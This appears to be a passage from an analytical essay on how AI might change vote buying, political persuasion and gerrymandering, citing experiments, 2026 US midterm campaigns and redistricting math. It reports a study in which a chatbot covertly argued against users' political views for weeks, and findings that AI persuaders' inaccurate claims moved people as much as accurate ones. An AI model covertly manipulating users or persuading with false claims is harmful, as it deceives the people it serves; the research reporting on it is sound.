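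Districts whose towns were more unequal in size got more money. Grants per head were 16 per cent higher in districts where this inequality was one standard deviation greater (a typical difference between districts). The result was no longer statistically significant when Catalinac and colleagues compared each district only with itself over time, perhaps because the relative sizes of towns barely change in a few years.

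They therefore turned to the electoral reform of 1994, which redrew every district. The city of Hachinohe, for example, had competed with several other cities, but was now in a district with ten small towns and villages. Across 341 towns that moved in this way, an increase of one standard deviation in inequality brought roughly 28 per cent more per head. The size of this effect is uncertain. The underlying coefficient is six times as large when the analysis also allows for changes in the number of people per seat, so the effects of the two changes may be hard to tell apart.

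If the theory is right, it also explains why studies of "core" and "swing" areas so often disagree. Within each Japanese district, the money went to the LDP's strongest towns. Across districts, it went, if anything, to those where the LDP was weaker, because they had unequal towns and needed larger prizes. A researcher with data on towns would therefore conclude that the party rewarded its core voters, while one with data on districts would conclude the opposite.

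### What better predictions would save

All of this worked without AI, because the LDP needed only a published list of results and politicians willing to lobby. AI is more useful to a party that wants to reward individuals, because it could reduce the money spent on people whose votes won't change.

Suppose a town has 10,000 voters, of whom 5 per cent, or 500 people, are persuadable. A model correctly identifies 80 per cent of them, or 400. If it also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 9,500 voters, the party pays 950 people who aren't persuadable. With a 1 per cent error rate, that number falls to 95. The last row of the table shows how much each person would get from a budget of $50,000.

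| | No model | 10% wrongly flagged | 1% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| People the party pays | 10,000 | 1,350 | 495 |
| Persuadable people among them | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Share of recipients who are persuadable | 5% | 30% | 81% |
| Payment to each person | $5 | $37 | $101 |

With the worse model, the party pays 13.5 per cent of the town and wastes about seven in ten payments. With the better one, it pays about 5 per cent and wastes one in five. Finding more of the persuadable voters helps much less than wrongly flagging fewer of the others. A model that found all 500 but still wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the others would waste about two-thirds of its payments. There are 19 other people for every persuadable one, so even a small error rate among them wastes a large share of the payments. *The Impact of Technologies in Political Campaigns* (2019) applies similar reasoning to canvassing,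 and models how a campaign's savings in money and activists depend on how precisely it can identify its rival's persuadable supporters.

A 1 per cent error rate may be out of reach, though, partly because the ballot is secret. A bank can train a model to predict defaults because it eventually learns who defaulted, but a party never learns how a particular person voted. It has to train its model on what people tell pollsters and, where they are public, records of who turned out. The model might predict survey answers very well and still be wrong about votes.

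A party also can't enforce a bargain with a voter just by predicting her vote well. Suppose a model uses a nurse's age, job and street to estimate a 90 per cent chance that she will vote for the government. If she takes the government's money and votes for the opposition, the estimate will still be 90 per cent, because her age, job and street haven't changed, and she will still get the money next time. The same applies to precincts. If officials pooled ballots from different precincts before counting them, a party could use AI to estimate how each precinct had voted. But precincts would have no reason to compete for rewards if the estimates didn't change when people changed their votes.

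If a model also used a voter's social media posts or her attendance at rallies, she would have a reason to change what she posts and which rallies she attends. The party might then be rewarding displays of loyalty from people who vote against it. Such a system could still work if voters feared that it could detect how they voted. Some voters already believe brokers who say they can find this out, and the claim may sound more convincing when it is about a computer.

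AI might do more to change the relationship between parties and brokers. A party with its own data on voters would depend less on what the broker tells it, and could notice when he had filled a rally with people who would have come anyway. If it could also pay voters directly through their phones, it might not need him to deliver anything. Under the swing-voter models, that should shift money from core voters to swing voters. But people return favours partly because they know the person who did them, and they may feel less grateful for a bank transfer from party headquarters than for a bag of food from a neighbour.

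Better data doesn't necessarily favour a narrow group. In *Should Politicians be Informed?*, Senkov and Samsonov (2024) model an election in which politicians can choose exactly who gets a local benefit, and compare it with one in which the benefit goes to people at random. In both, poorer voters value the benefit more and lean towards the challenger. When the budget is small, the informed incumbent wins by spending all of it on the challenger's poorer supporters, whom the challenger then can't afford to win back. The benefit goes to people who need it, and voters as a whole are better off than with uninformed politicians.

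When the budget is large, the challenger instead tries to win over incumbent supporters who might switch, and the incumbent keeps them by matching the offer. Only this group gets anything. If the poorest voters value the benefit half as much as having their own party in power, the group is a tenth of the electorate, and it is better off than the challenger's supporters. The model assumes that politicians can keep whatever they don't spend, so better information also saves them money.

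### Data and benefits in recent campaigns

Parties use personal data to decide whom to make offers to. For example, Senkov and Samsonov say that Vlaams Belang, a Flemish nationalist party in Belgium, uses individual data to find potential supporters and then targets them with offers of benefits. They also note that during the pandemic the party called for support for small business owners without clear evidence that this group needed help most. These were campaign promises by a party in opposition, so they are better evidence of its messages than of who received public money.

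India's ruling party, the BJP, has for years sent its workers to visit and phone people who receive government welfare, to remind them who is behind it. The party is campaigning to people who already receive welfare, which is different from choosing recipients for their votes. But a party that knows what each household gets from the state has much of the data it would need to choose them that way.

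In November 2026, Indian politicians argued over linking welfare to the electoral register. The minister for local government, Rajiv Ranjan Singh, said that voter identity cards would replace Aadhaar, India's national identity number, as the basis for benefits under his ministry's schemes. He argued that anyone could get an Aadhaar card in five minutes. IANS's *Rahul Gandhi, Rajiv Ranjan Singh engage in war of words* (2026) reports that the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi called this a way of stealing elections and asked whether pensions and food rations would be next. Nair (2026), in *Congress terms voter ID rule for welfare scheme benefits access ‘rights chori’*, reports the same objection from Gandhi's Congress party. A BJP member of parliament replied that the minister had issued no order, and that the Congress government of Karnataka had announced a similar rule (IANS's *Rahul Gandhi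 opposes Voter ID-welfare link at Centre* (2026)).

A voter card could link each recipient to a polling area, and so to that area's results, though it doesn't reveal how its holder voted. A government with that link could reward loyal areas through payments to individuals, which are harder to spot than a new road. Tying payments to voter cards would also exclude people who had dropped off the register, whatever their politics. None of these reports mentions AI, and matching a list of recipients to the voter register doesn't require it.

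The best-known American case used private money. In October 2024 America PAC, a campaign group Elon Musk set up to support Donald Trump, began giving $1 million a day to registered voters in swing states who signed its petition. The day before the election, a Philadelphia judge let the giveaway continue. The group paid for signatures and could not see how anyone voted. The offer was open to every registered voter in seven states, so it involved little targeting. A campaign could use the list of signatures to decide whom to contact later, and AI might help with that, but there seems to be no public evidence that AI helped choose who got the money.

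## Can AI messages replace benefits to voters?

A message can replace a benefit if it leaves a voter content with less, though the party still needs as many voters as before. AI is already better than skilled people at changing minds in a written conversation. So far it has done much less to get voters to take part in these conversations, and most of the effect on their opinions fades within months.

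### Telling different groups different things

Suppose a challenger needs 51 of 100 votes. He has settled on one of three plans, and voters think each is equally likely. The table shows what each plan would be worth to each voter, compared with leaving things as they are.

| Plan | 40 city voters | 40 country voters | 20 other voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tram | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| Rural roads | −3 | +2 | −1 |
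| Stadium | −1 | −1 | −1 |

He actually plans to build the stadium, which everyone would reject. He truthfully tells city voters that he won't build the roads. That leaves the tram or the stadium, so they expect to gain 0.5 on average and vote for him. He tells country voters, also truthfully, that he won't build the tram, and they vote for him for the same reason. He wins by 80 votes to 20 and makes all 100 voters worse off.

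An announcement to the whole electorate could not have achieved this, because under every plan a city voter and a country voter together lose more than they gain. If both had the same information, at least one would expect to lose.

*Targeted Advertising in Elections* (Titova, 2024) models when this kind of campaign succeeds. Voters in the model can verify what the challenger tells them, so he can mislead them only by leaving things out. He slants each message towards what its recipient wants and makes it just informative enough to persuade. Targeting changes the result only if he needs the votes of people who want opposite things. In that case, he can beat even a status quo that is exactly what the median voter wants. Polarisation improves his odds because voters far from the status quo prefer a wider range of alternatives to it.

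A very suspicious city voter could see through the stadium campaign by reasoning that the challenger can't win without country voters, that he must have told them something equally encouraging, and that only the stadium fits both messages. Few voters are likely to reason this way. They could work it out much more easily if they could read each other's advertisements, and Titova finds that publicising all political ads helps voters.

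Making information public does not always protect voters. In Alonso and Câmara (2016), *Persuading Voters*, a politician chooses what to investigate, and everyone sees the result. Suppose a reform would take 5 units from each person in one of three equal groups and give 1 unit to each person in the other two, but nobody knows which group would lose. Everyone expects to lose 1 unit on average, so the reform has no support. The politician then commissions an honest study to identify the losers. Whichever group it names, the other two vote for the reform and it passes. Before the result is known, every voter would therefore expect to be better off without the study.

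The reform always has the support of two-thirds of voters, so the coalition is not small. The politician gains by waiting to see which two-thirds will support it. A unanimity rule would stop the reform, and Alonso and Câmara work out when a majority of voters would prefer a stricter voting rule for this reason.

Neither method needs AI. But a campaign that wants to send each voter a different account of its plans, true but incomplete, has to write many messages and track who has heard what. AI makes both tasks much cheaper.

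### Changing what voters want

A leader might also change voters' preferences to match his own. In *Polarization by Design*, an elite needs the support of half the public for any policy and can pay to shift opinion, with large shifts costing disproportionately more than small ones. Suppose a policy is worth 4 units to the elite, and moving opinion by 10 points costs 1 unit, by 20 points 4 units and by 40 points 16. The elite will then pay to shift opinion by up to 20 points. If AI cuts these costs by three-quarters, the elite will pay for a shift of up to 40 points, so it could adopt a policy that only 10 per cent of people supported at first.

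The model also predicts that an elite without rivals will prefer a divided public. Suppose 65 per cent of people support the current policy, but there is an even chance that the elite will want the opposite policy next year. Lowering support by 15 points next year, to 50 per cent, would cost 2.25 units. Lowering it by 5 points now would cost 0.25 units, and lowering it by another 10 next year, if necessary, would cost 1. Starting now reduces the expected cost from about 1.13 units to 0.75, so the elite erodes support for a policy it still favours.

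If two elites alternate in power, an evenly divided public is also easy for the rival to win over. Each elite may therefore prefer to build a majority that is expensive for the other to overturn. As a result, cheaper persuasion can either increase or reduce polarisation.

The elite in this model always needs the support of half the public. That requirement limits what the elite can do when persuasion is expensive, but it limits almost nothing when persuasion is nearly free, even though everyone still votes. How close AI brings us to that situation depends on how much it can change people's opinions, and for how long.

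### What AI can do in a conversation

The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In three experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

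The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, were paid to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later returned after about eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
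| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans.

The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited its replies to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart.

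Conversations about candidates have moved American opinion less. In a study that *Nature* published in 2025, Trump supporters who talked to a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris for about six minutes moved nearly four points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Harris supporters moved towards Trump by a little over two points, and in Canada and Poland the average shift was about ten (Brewminate). Americans may have been harder to move because they already knew so much about both candidates.

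Even the smaller effects are large by campaign standards. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

AI can also change what people do. In a fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people gave 21 pence more after talking to the AI and 7 pence more after talking to professional fundraisers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour too. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be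 uncorrelated, so a 13-point change in opinion may not produce a similar change in votes.

### How much does personalisation add?

Most of an AI message's effect on opinion comes from its general argument, not from tailoring it to the recipient. In experiments published in *Science* in 2025, almost 77,000 people talked to 19 language models about hundreds of political issues, and adapting the argument to the individual moved opinion less than one percentage point further. Other researchers have compared tailored AI messages with a single generic one and found little difference. So if a good general message moves opinion by 10 points, a personalised one might move it by 10.5.

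This fits the finding that AI persuades by making many claims. A party can send a voter 37 claims about rent control without knowing her browsing history. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, so a party has little need to find out which kinds of voters it can persuade.

A party with a persuasive general message has less reason to target a narrow group, because it can send the same message to everyone at almost no extra cost. Money is different because a party has to take it from one voter to give it to another.

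This result doesn't rule out the stadium campaign. The personalisation experiments vary how a chatbot argues for one position, whereas the challenger in the example tells city and country voters different facts about what he will do, and wins because of it. No experiment seems to have tested whether AI can win votes that way. A good one would take a real platform with several parts, let an AI choose what to tell groups with opposing interests about it, and compare their votes with those of people who had read the whole platform.

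### Getting voters to listen

People in these experiments had agreed to take part, and researchers paid them. Voters have no such reason to spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a party's chatbot. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that David Rand, who worked on the *Nature* study, considers it hard to get people to engage.

Campaigns that have used AI to text voters get few replies. In the 2026 race for a seat on Wisconsin's supreme court, a group supporting Chris Taylor used an AI assistant to text voters it had identified as undecided. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9 per cent. A firm that sells AI texting reported higher rates in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). It said that 5 to 10 per cent of people reply and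 that 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts, which is between 0.5 and 2 per cent of all recipients.

Joe Biden won Arizona in 2020 by 10,457 votes, so 5,229 of his voters could have reversed the result by switching to Donald Trump. Even if a chatbot changed the vote of one in ten people who replied, which is a generous assumption, the Trump campaign would have had to text about 5.8 million Biden voters at Wisconsin's response rate. Only 1.7 million people in Arizona voted for Biden. In Hendon, which Labour won by 15 votes in 2024, fewer than 9,000 texts would have been enough, but no party could have known in advance that the result would be so close.

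A company that runs a popular chatbot wouldn't have this problem, since people already talk to it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much such a company could change users' views. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did too, but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

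Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. That seems right for a campaign's chatbot. But if only 1 per cent of voters agree to an open conversation, a 21-point effect on them moves opinion across the electorate by about 0.2 points. A 1-point effect on everyone would be five times as large. Covert persuasion could therefore matter in a close election if most voters used the same chatbot and its owner was willing to risk being caught. (The experiment measured opinion on one policy, and votes may be harder to move.)

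### AI in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns spent heavily on AI in 2026, but mainly on advertisements. By mid-October they had spent $137 million on AI-generated ads, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). The total later reached at least $187 million, more than 3,000 times the total for the 2024 cycle, and about 90 per cent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). More than 70 per cent of AI campaign videos did not disclose that they used AI (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026).

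In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that none of this had much effect. If the ads had worked, the Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He also cites a campaign whose chatbot got replies from only 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted.

The polling argument is fairly weak. Many things can cause a four-point error, and the Republicans might have done slightly worse without the ads. The failure of a video made with AI also wouldn't tell us much about long conversations with AI. The low response rates are better evidence because they directly measure whether people respond, a step that the experiments leave out. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also concludes that AI's advantage over professionals probably doesn't extend outside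 the lab, but stresses that this is hard to measure.

Republican campaigns also used AI to decide what to say. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Aaru, a company whose software simulates the voters in an area so that a campaign can poll the simulated voters or test an advertisement on them. Campaigns that use it say it is much faster and cheaper than ordinary polling. This could help a party find the best general message, which the experiments suggest matters more than personalising messages.

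AI comes closest to replacing campaign workers in texting. Tom Carroll, who runs the texting company Convos, told NPR that he was offering campaigns "the greatest volunteer you've ever had", one that replies within 30 seconds in any language. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. By July, it had about half that many. A human still almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter answers.

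Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in a heavily Republican part of West Virginia, used AI chatbots to text voters although he describes himself as "pretty against AI" (CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*). Without chatbots, a candidate like him may have no conversation with voters at all. Others in the business refuse to use chatbots. The head of a company that works for progressive campaigns told NPR that a chatbot might give voters false information, or that someone might goad it into writing something horrific in the candidate's name.

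Replacing volunteers with chatbots could affect the winning coalition even if the chatbots persuade nobody. A party needs its activists' work as well as their votes, so it has an extra reason to listen to them. Suppose a campaign needs 200,000 conversations with voters and each of its 1,000 volunteers can hold 200. If a policy drives away half the volunteers, the campaign loses 100,000 conversations. If chatbots can hold those conversations instead, it loses only the volunteers' 500 votes.

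Whether this would make government serve fewer people depends on what the activists want. If they hold a party to promises that help most of its voters, a party that needed them less could drop those promises more safely. But activists are few and often have unusual views, so the party might instead pay more attention to everyone else. The chatbots could help with that, since they record what voters ask about. Deseret News (2026) reports that Convos gives campaigns detailed information on voters' most common questions and frustrations. A party could use this information to choose better policies, or just to improve how it words its messages.

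### Fading effects and rival messages

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was too small to detect. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

A government that wanted to replace a hospital with messages would therefore have to keep sending them for years or concentrate them just before an election. Voters without a hospital are reminded that they lack one whenever they are ill. Messages may work better as replacements for benefits that voters rarely notice, such as flood defences not yet needed. A government could neglect those and talk about something else.

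If both parties send equally persuasive messages, they still have to compete on the benefits they provide. Suppose the government offers each voter a benefit worth 3 and its rival offers one worth 2. If only the rival sends messages, and they are worth another 1.5 to each voter, the rival wins with a total of 3.5. If the government's messages are also worth 1.5, its total rises to 4.5 and it wins. Messages replace benefits only when one party is better at persuading, or when the messages make voters care less about what either party offers.

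One side could well have more persuasive AI than the other. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI may give power to whoever can best afford the most capable systems, or to the companies that build them and decide which positions their models will generate arguments for. But they also suggest that cheap persuasion might help small charities and grassroots campaigns compete with richer rivals.

Messages could make voters care less about benefits by turning them into firm supporters. In the swing-voter model, with three groups of equal size, each undecided voter got 1.74 units and each firm supporter 0.63. If messages made one undecided voter 90 per cent likely to back the government, the parties' best offer to her would fall from 1.74 to 0.63. An effect of the size seen in experiments, which would raise her likelihood of backing the government from 50 to 60 per cent, would lower the offer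 only to 1.67. Once that effect had faded to 2 points, the offer would be back at almost exactly 1.74.

No experiment seems to have directly measured how much of a benefit to voters AI messages can replace. Researchers could do so by varying both the benefit a candidate promises and whether people talk to the candidate's chatbot. If a candidate with a chatbot and a $100 tax credit won the same share of the vote as one with no chatbot and a $150 credit, the messages would be worth $50 a voter. Repeating the vote six months later would show how much of that effect remained.

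### Labels and advertising rules

NPR reports that California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell people in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant. This disclosure may not make the messages less persuasive. Everyone in the *Nature* experiments knew they were talking to an AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect. Knowing that a campaign wants to persuade them seems to bother people more. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), people in the United States and Britain found persuasive outreach less acceptable than outreach that wasn't meant to persuade, and saw it as a greater threat to their freedom.

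The European Union has gone much further. Its regulation on political advertising, which came fully into force in October 2025, requires every political ad to carry a label showing who paid for it and which election or law it concerns. The advertiser must also disclose how much it spent and whether it targeted the ad. Advertisers may target people online only with data those people supplied themselves and explicitly agreed to have used for political ads. They may not use profiles based on sensitive data such as political opinions, religion or ethnic origin, even with consent. The regulation also provides for a public archive of online political ads.

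The archive resembles Titova's remedy, since it would let country voters see what the challenger had told the city. But Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political ads in the EU, and Meta followed in July 2025. Both complained that the rules were too difficult to apply. The regulation has removed much of the advertising it was meant to make transparent. Parties can still use ordinary posts and their own mailing lists. It is less clear how the rules apply to a party's own chatbot, which gives each voter different answers, so there may be no single advertisement to archive.

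## How far can precisely drawn districts cut the votes needed to govern?

A party can also win with fewer votes by choosing which voters share a district, without persuading or paying anyone. In theory this could greatly reduce the number of votes it needs, but in practice the reduction is modest. Before the 2026 midterms, nine American states redrew their House of Representatives districts, mostly to help Republicans. The new maps lowered by about one percentage point the share of the national vote that Republicans needed to keep the House, but they still lost it heavily.

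### Packing and cracking

In many American states, the legislature draws the House districts. A party that controls the legislature can gerrymander, or draw the boundaries to help its own candidates. It packs some of the other party's voters into a few districts, which that party wins by huge margins, and cracks the rest, spreading them over many districts that it narrowly loses.

Suppose a state has ten districts with 100 voters each, and 42 per cent of voters support the party that draws the map. The party draws six districts in which 53 per cent of voters support it, which uses 318 of its 420 supporters. The other 102 live in the remaining four districts, where they make up 25.5 per cent of voters. The party wins six of the ten seats with 58 per cent of voters against it.

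Political scientists often measure this advantage with the efficiency gap, which compares the votes each side wastes. A vote is wasted if it goes to a loser or if the winner didn't need it. Here the party wastes 3 votes in each district it wins and 25.5 in each district it loses, for a total of 120. Its opponents waste 47 in each of the six districts they lose and 24.5 in each of the four they win, for a total of 380. The difference is 26 per cent of all votes, which corresponds to 2.6 extra seats out of ten.

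The party's six seats are far from safe. Analysts often assume a uniform swing, in which a party's share of the vote changes by the same amount in every district. If the swing against the party is just over 3 points, it loses all six seats.

A more cautious party could aim for 58 per cent in the six districts, which is 8 points above half instead of 3. That takes 348 of its 420 supporters and leaves 72 for the other four districts, which must then be 82 per cent opponents. It may be impossible to draw such districts, because some of the party's supporters live in almost every neighbourhood. If no district can be more than about 75 per cent opponents, the party can win six seats with 53 per cent in each, or five seats with 58 per cent, which is one seat short of a majority.

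A larger cushion also means the party needs more votes. If it gets 25 per cent in each packed district, winning the other six takes 40 per cent of the statewide vote, plus 0.6 points for every point of cushion. A 3-point cushion therefore requires 41.8 per cent, and an 8-point cushion 44.8 per cent.

### Planning for a bad year

A party has to choose its cushion before it knows how large the swing will be. If swings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, a party with a 3-point cushion has a 23 per cent chance of losing all its seats, and a party with an 8-point cushion has a 2 per cent chance.

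Better forecasts would let the party take the same risk with fewer votes. If its forecasts are typically off by 4 points, it needs a cushion of 6.6 points, and so 43.9 per cent of the statewide vote, to keep the chance of disaster at 5 per cent. If they were typically off by only 2 points, it would need a cushion of 3.3 points and 42 per cent of the vote, a reduction of about one in every 50 votes cast.

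In *Optimal Gerrymandering*, the economists John Friedman and Richard Holden (2008) assume that the party has an imperfect estimate of how strongly each voter leans, whereas packing and cracking treats voters as either supporters or opponents. They find that the party should put its strongest supporters in the same districts as its strongest opponents, with the supporters in a slight majority. Since neither group is likely to change its mind, 51 committed supporters can outvote 49 committed opponents even in a bad year for the party. If the 51 were lukewarm, the party would lose the district if two of them defected. The party then matches its next-strongest supporters with its next-strongest opponents, and so on. Voters nearer the middle end up in the districts the party is most likely to lose.

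Anton Kolotilin and Alexander Wolitzky show in *The Economics of Partisan Gerrymandering* that the best map depends on what the party is unsure about. Matching extremes works best when the party is mainly unsure about a national swing that moves everyone, but packing opponents works better when it is mainly unsure how each individual will vote. They estimate from precinct results in recent House elections that uncertainty about individuals is the larger problem, and that ordinary packing and cracking is close to the best a party can do.

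If AI made individual voters much more predictable, a party drawing the map might therefore do best to place its strongest opponents in districts it wins narrowly but reliably, instead of packing them into districts that elect one of their own. Those opponents would then be a permanent minority in their districts.

Such a map would be hard to draw. In both models, the party can put any voter in any district, but real districts are connected areas, and strong supporters and strong opponents often live far apart. A mapmaker who learns that one woman on a street disagrees with all her neighbours can't usefully draw a boundary around her house.

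### How computers draw and test maps

Districting software treats a state as a network. Each precinct is a point with a population and a record of past votes, and a line joins any two precincts that share a border. A legal map divides the points into connected groups with nearly equal populations. A computer can't check every legal map because there are far too many, so it has to search a subset of them.

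A program searching for a partisan map can start from any legal map. It makes a small random change, such as moving a precinct into a neighboring district, and rejects the change if it splits a district in two or makes the districts' populations too unequal. Otherwise, it scores the new map, for example by the average number of seats the party would win in 1,000 simulated elections with different swings. If the score rises, the program keeps the change. Early on, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, because a map that no single change can improve may still be far from the best. It may repeat these steps millions of times.

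A method called ReCom, short for recombination, makes larger changes. It merges two neighbouring districts, links all their precincts in a random branching pattern without loops, and cuts one link to form two new districts with nearly equal populations.

Researchers can use the same program to detect gerrymandering. They have it draw thousands of maps using only the legal rules and no voting data, then use past election results to work out who would have won each district. Suppose a party wins four seats in 3,000 of 5,000 such maps, five seats in 1,950 and six seats in 50. If the real map gives the party six seats, the mapmaker probably favoured it, because it wins that many in only 1 per cent of the maps drawn without voting data.

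This test accounts for where people live, which a simple comparison of votes and seats doesn't. When like-minded people live close together, a map can favour one party without anyone intending it. An independent commission drew California's old map without looking at political data, yet Democrats won about six more seats in 2024 than expected from their votes, according to an Associated Press analysis in the Sentinel Colorado.

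Several recent studies use random maps. *Gerrymandering and geographic polarization have reduced electoral competition* (2025) compares each state's real House map with 5,000 simulated ones. *Free Elections in the Free State* (2025) finds that New Hampshire's state senate map consistently leans Republican and lies outside the typical range of neutral maps. In *Computational Redistricting of Iowa's Congressional Districts*, Wang and Merrill (2025) drew 215 random maps of Iowa's four districts and found evidence that the state had rejected its first proposed map for partisan reasons.

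Which party a map favours can depend on how bias is measured. If a party wins 65 per cent of the seats with 60 per cent of the vote, the map favours it by the standard of proportional representation. The same map favours its opponents by the efficiency gap, which treats 70 per cent of the seats as neutral for 60 per cent of the vote. *'Partisan Bias' is Like 'Cancer'* (2025) examines such conflicts between eight measures, using random maps for Congress and the state legislatures in seven states.

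A party can also use random maps to avoid being caught. In the imaginary state, a map that gave the party five seats would look normal, because 39 per cent of the neutral maps also give it five. The party would still have one more seat than most neutral maps give it.

Detecting a gerrymander is useful only where a court will act on it. In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the US Supreme Court ruled that federal courts can't strike down a map for favouring a party. Some state courts can, and a Utah court did so before the 2026 election.

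### What newer AI could add

None of these search methods needs a language model, and most of the gain from using computers came before the current generation of AI. There seems to be no public evidence that AI drew any of the 2025–26 maps. The Democratic consultant Paul Mitchell drew California's map, and Adam Kincaid, a Republican redistricting strategist, testified in court that he drew the Texas map.

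AI could improve forecasts of how each neighbourhood will vote, especially where past results are a poor guide, such as in suburbs that have grown quickly. But the largest error in 2026 was in forecasting national opinion. Better data on individual streets in 2024 would not have let mapmakers predict how unpopular the president would be two years later.

Where state courts restrict gerrymandering, AI might help mapmakers more by making a partisan map look neutral. A program could search for maps that win the most seats while staying within the normal range on every common measure of bias. A language model could then write a plausible reason for each boundary, such as keeping a group of river towns together. The legislature would still have to choose that map over thousands of others with equally plausible reasons, and emails or testimony might reveal why.

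AI could also make it easier to redraw maps often, so a party wouldn't have to forecast its support as far ahead. If that support drifts at random, the typical forecast error is more than twice as large after ten years as after two, so a party drawing a map for a single election can accept smaller expected margins in the districts it plans to win. But drawing the map is a small part of the work. The fight over the 2026 districts lasted about 440 days, according to ABC News' *9 states have new US House districts for the midterm elections* (2026), and much of it took place in courts and referendum campaigns.

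Opponents could use the same tools. A small campaign group with no specialist staff might use AI to test a proposed map within hours of its release or draw a neutral alternative for a court to consider.

### The American redrawing of 2025–26

American states normally redraw their districts once a decade, after the census. In July 2025, President Trump urged Texas Republicans to redraw theirs early to protect the party's narrow House majority. Trump had won 56 per cent of the Texas vote in 2024 and carried 27 of the 38 districts. Under the new map, he would have carried 30 (The Texas Tribune, 2025). California's Democrats responded with a new map, which voters approved, and other states followed.

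In April 2026, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Louisiana v. Callais* made partisan districts easier to draw. The Voting Rights Act had protected some districts in which Black or Hispanic voters could elect the candidate they preferred, so a party couldn't freely split those voters among several districts. The ruling weakened that protection and gave states a stronger defence if they said their aim was partisan. Since most Black voters in the South are Democrats, a map that splits up Democrats will often split up Black voters too.

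Louisiana, Alabama and Tennessee soon targeted districts where Black voters had elected their preferred candidates. Tennessee's legislature cut the Black share of voting-age residents in the Memphis district from 60.3 to 31.7 per cent, according to Axios' *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win*. Tennessee's mapmakers did not need better software to do this, but they did need the law to change.

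The table shows the seats each new map aimed to gain. It combines targets from *Election Shows that Democrats Destroyed Trump's Gerrymandering Scheme* (Bisognano, 2026) with early results from *Who won the redistricting war?* (Oppenheim, 2026) and a later CNN count.

| State | Party the map was meant to help | Seats targeted | Targeted seats won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Republicans | 5 | 1 |
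| Florida | Republicans | 4 | 0 |
| Ohio | Republicans | 2 | 0 |
| North Carolina | Republicans | 1 | 0 |
| Alabama | Republicans | 1 | 0 |
| Tennessee | Republicans | 1 | 1 |
| Louisiana | Republicans | 1 | Went to a runoff |
| California | Democrats | 5 | 5 |
| Utah | Democrats | 1 | 1 |

These maps had different origins. Cameron (2026) points out in *Why Republican redistricting flopped* that Ohio's constitution required a new map and that a court imposed Utah's. Missouri's Republicans also drew a map, but the courts stopped them from using it in November. Virginia's supreme court overturned a Democratic redraw that voters had approved.

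Axios estimated before the election that Democrats had to do 4.9 points better than Kamala Harris did in 2024 to win a majority of seats under the new districts, up from 3.1 points under the old ones. Harris lost the national vote by 1.5 points, so the new maps raised the national lead that Democrats needed from about 1.6 points to 3.4.

A lead of 3.4 points gives Democrats 51.7 per cent of the votes cast for the two main parties, so Republicans could keep the House with 48.3 per cent. The next table compares this share with those under the old maps and in 2012, after an earlier round of Republican gerrymandering.

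| Districts | National lead Democrats needed | Share of the two-party vote with which Republicans could keep the House |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 5.6 points | 47.2% |
| 2024 | 1.6 points | 49.2% |
| 2026, as drawn by June | 3.4 points | 48.3% |

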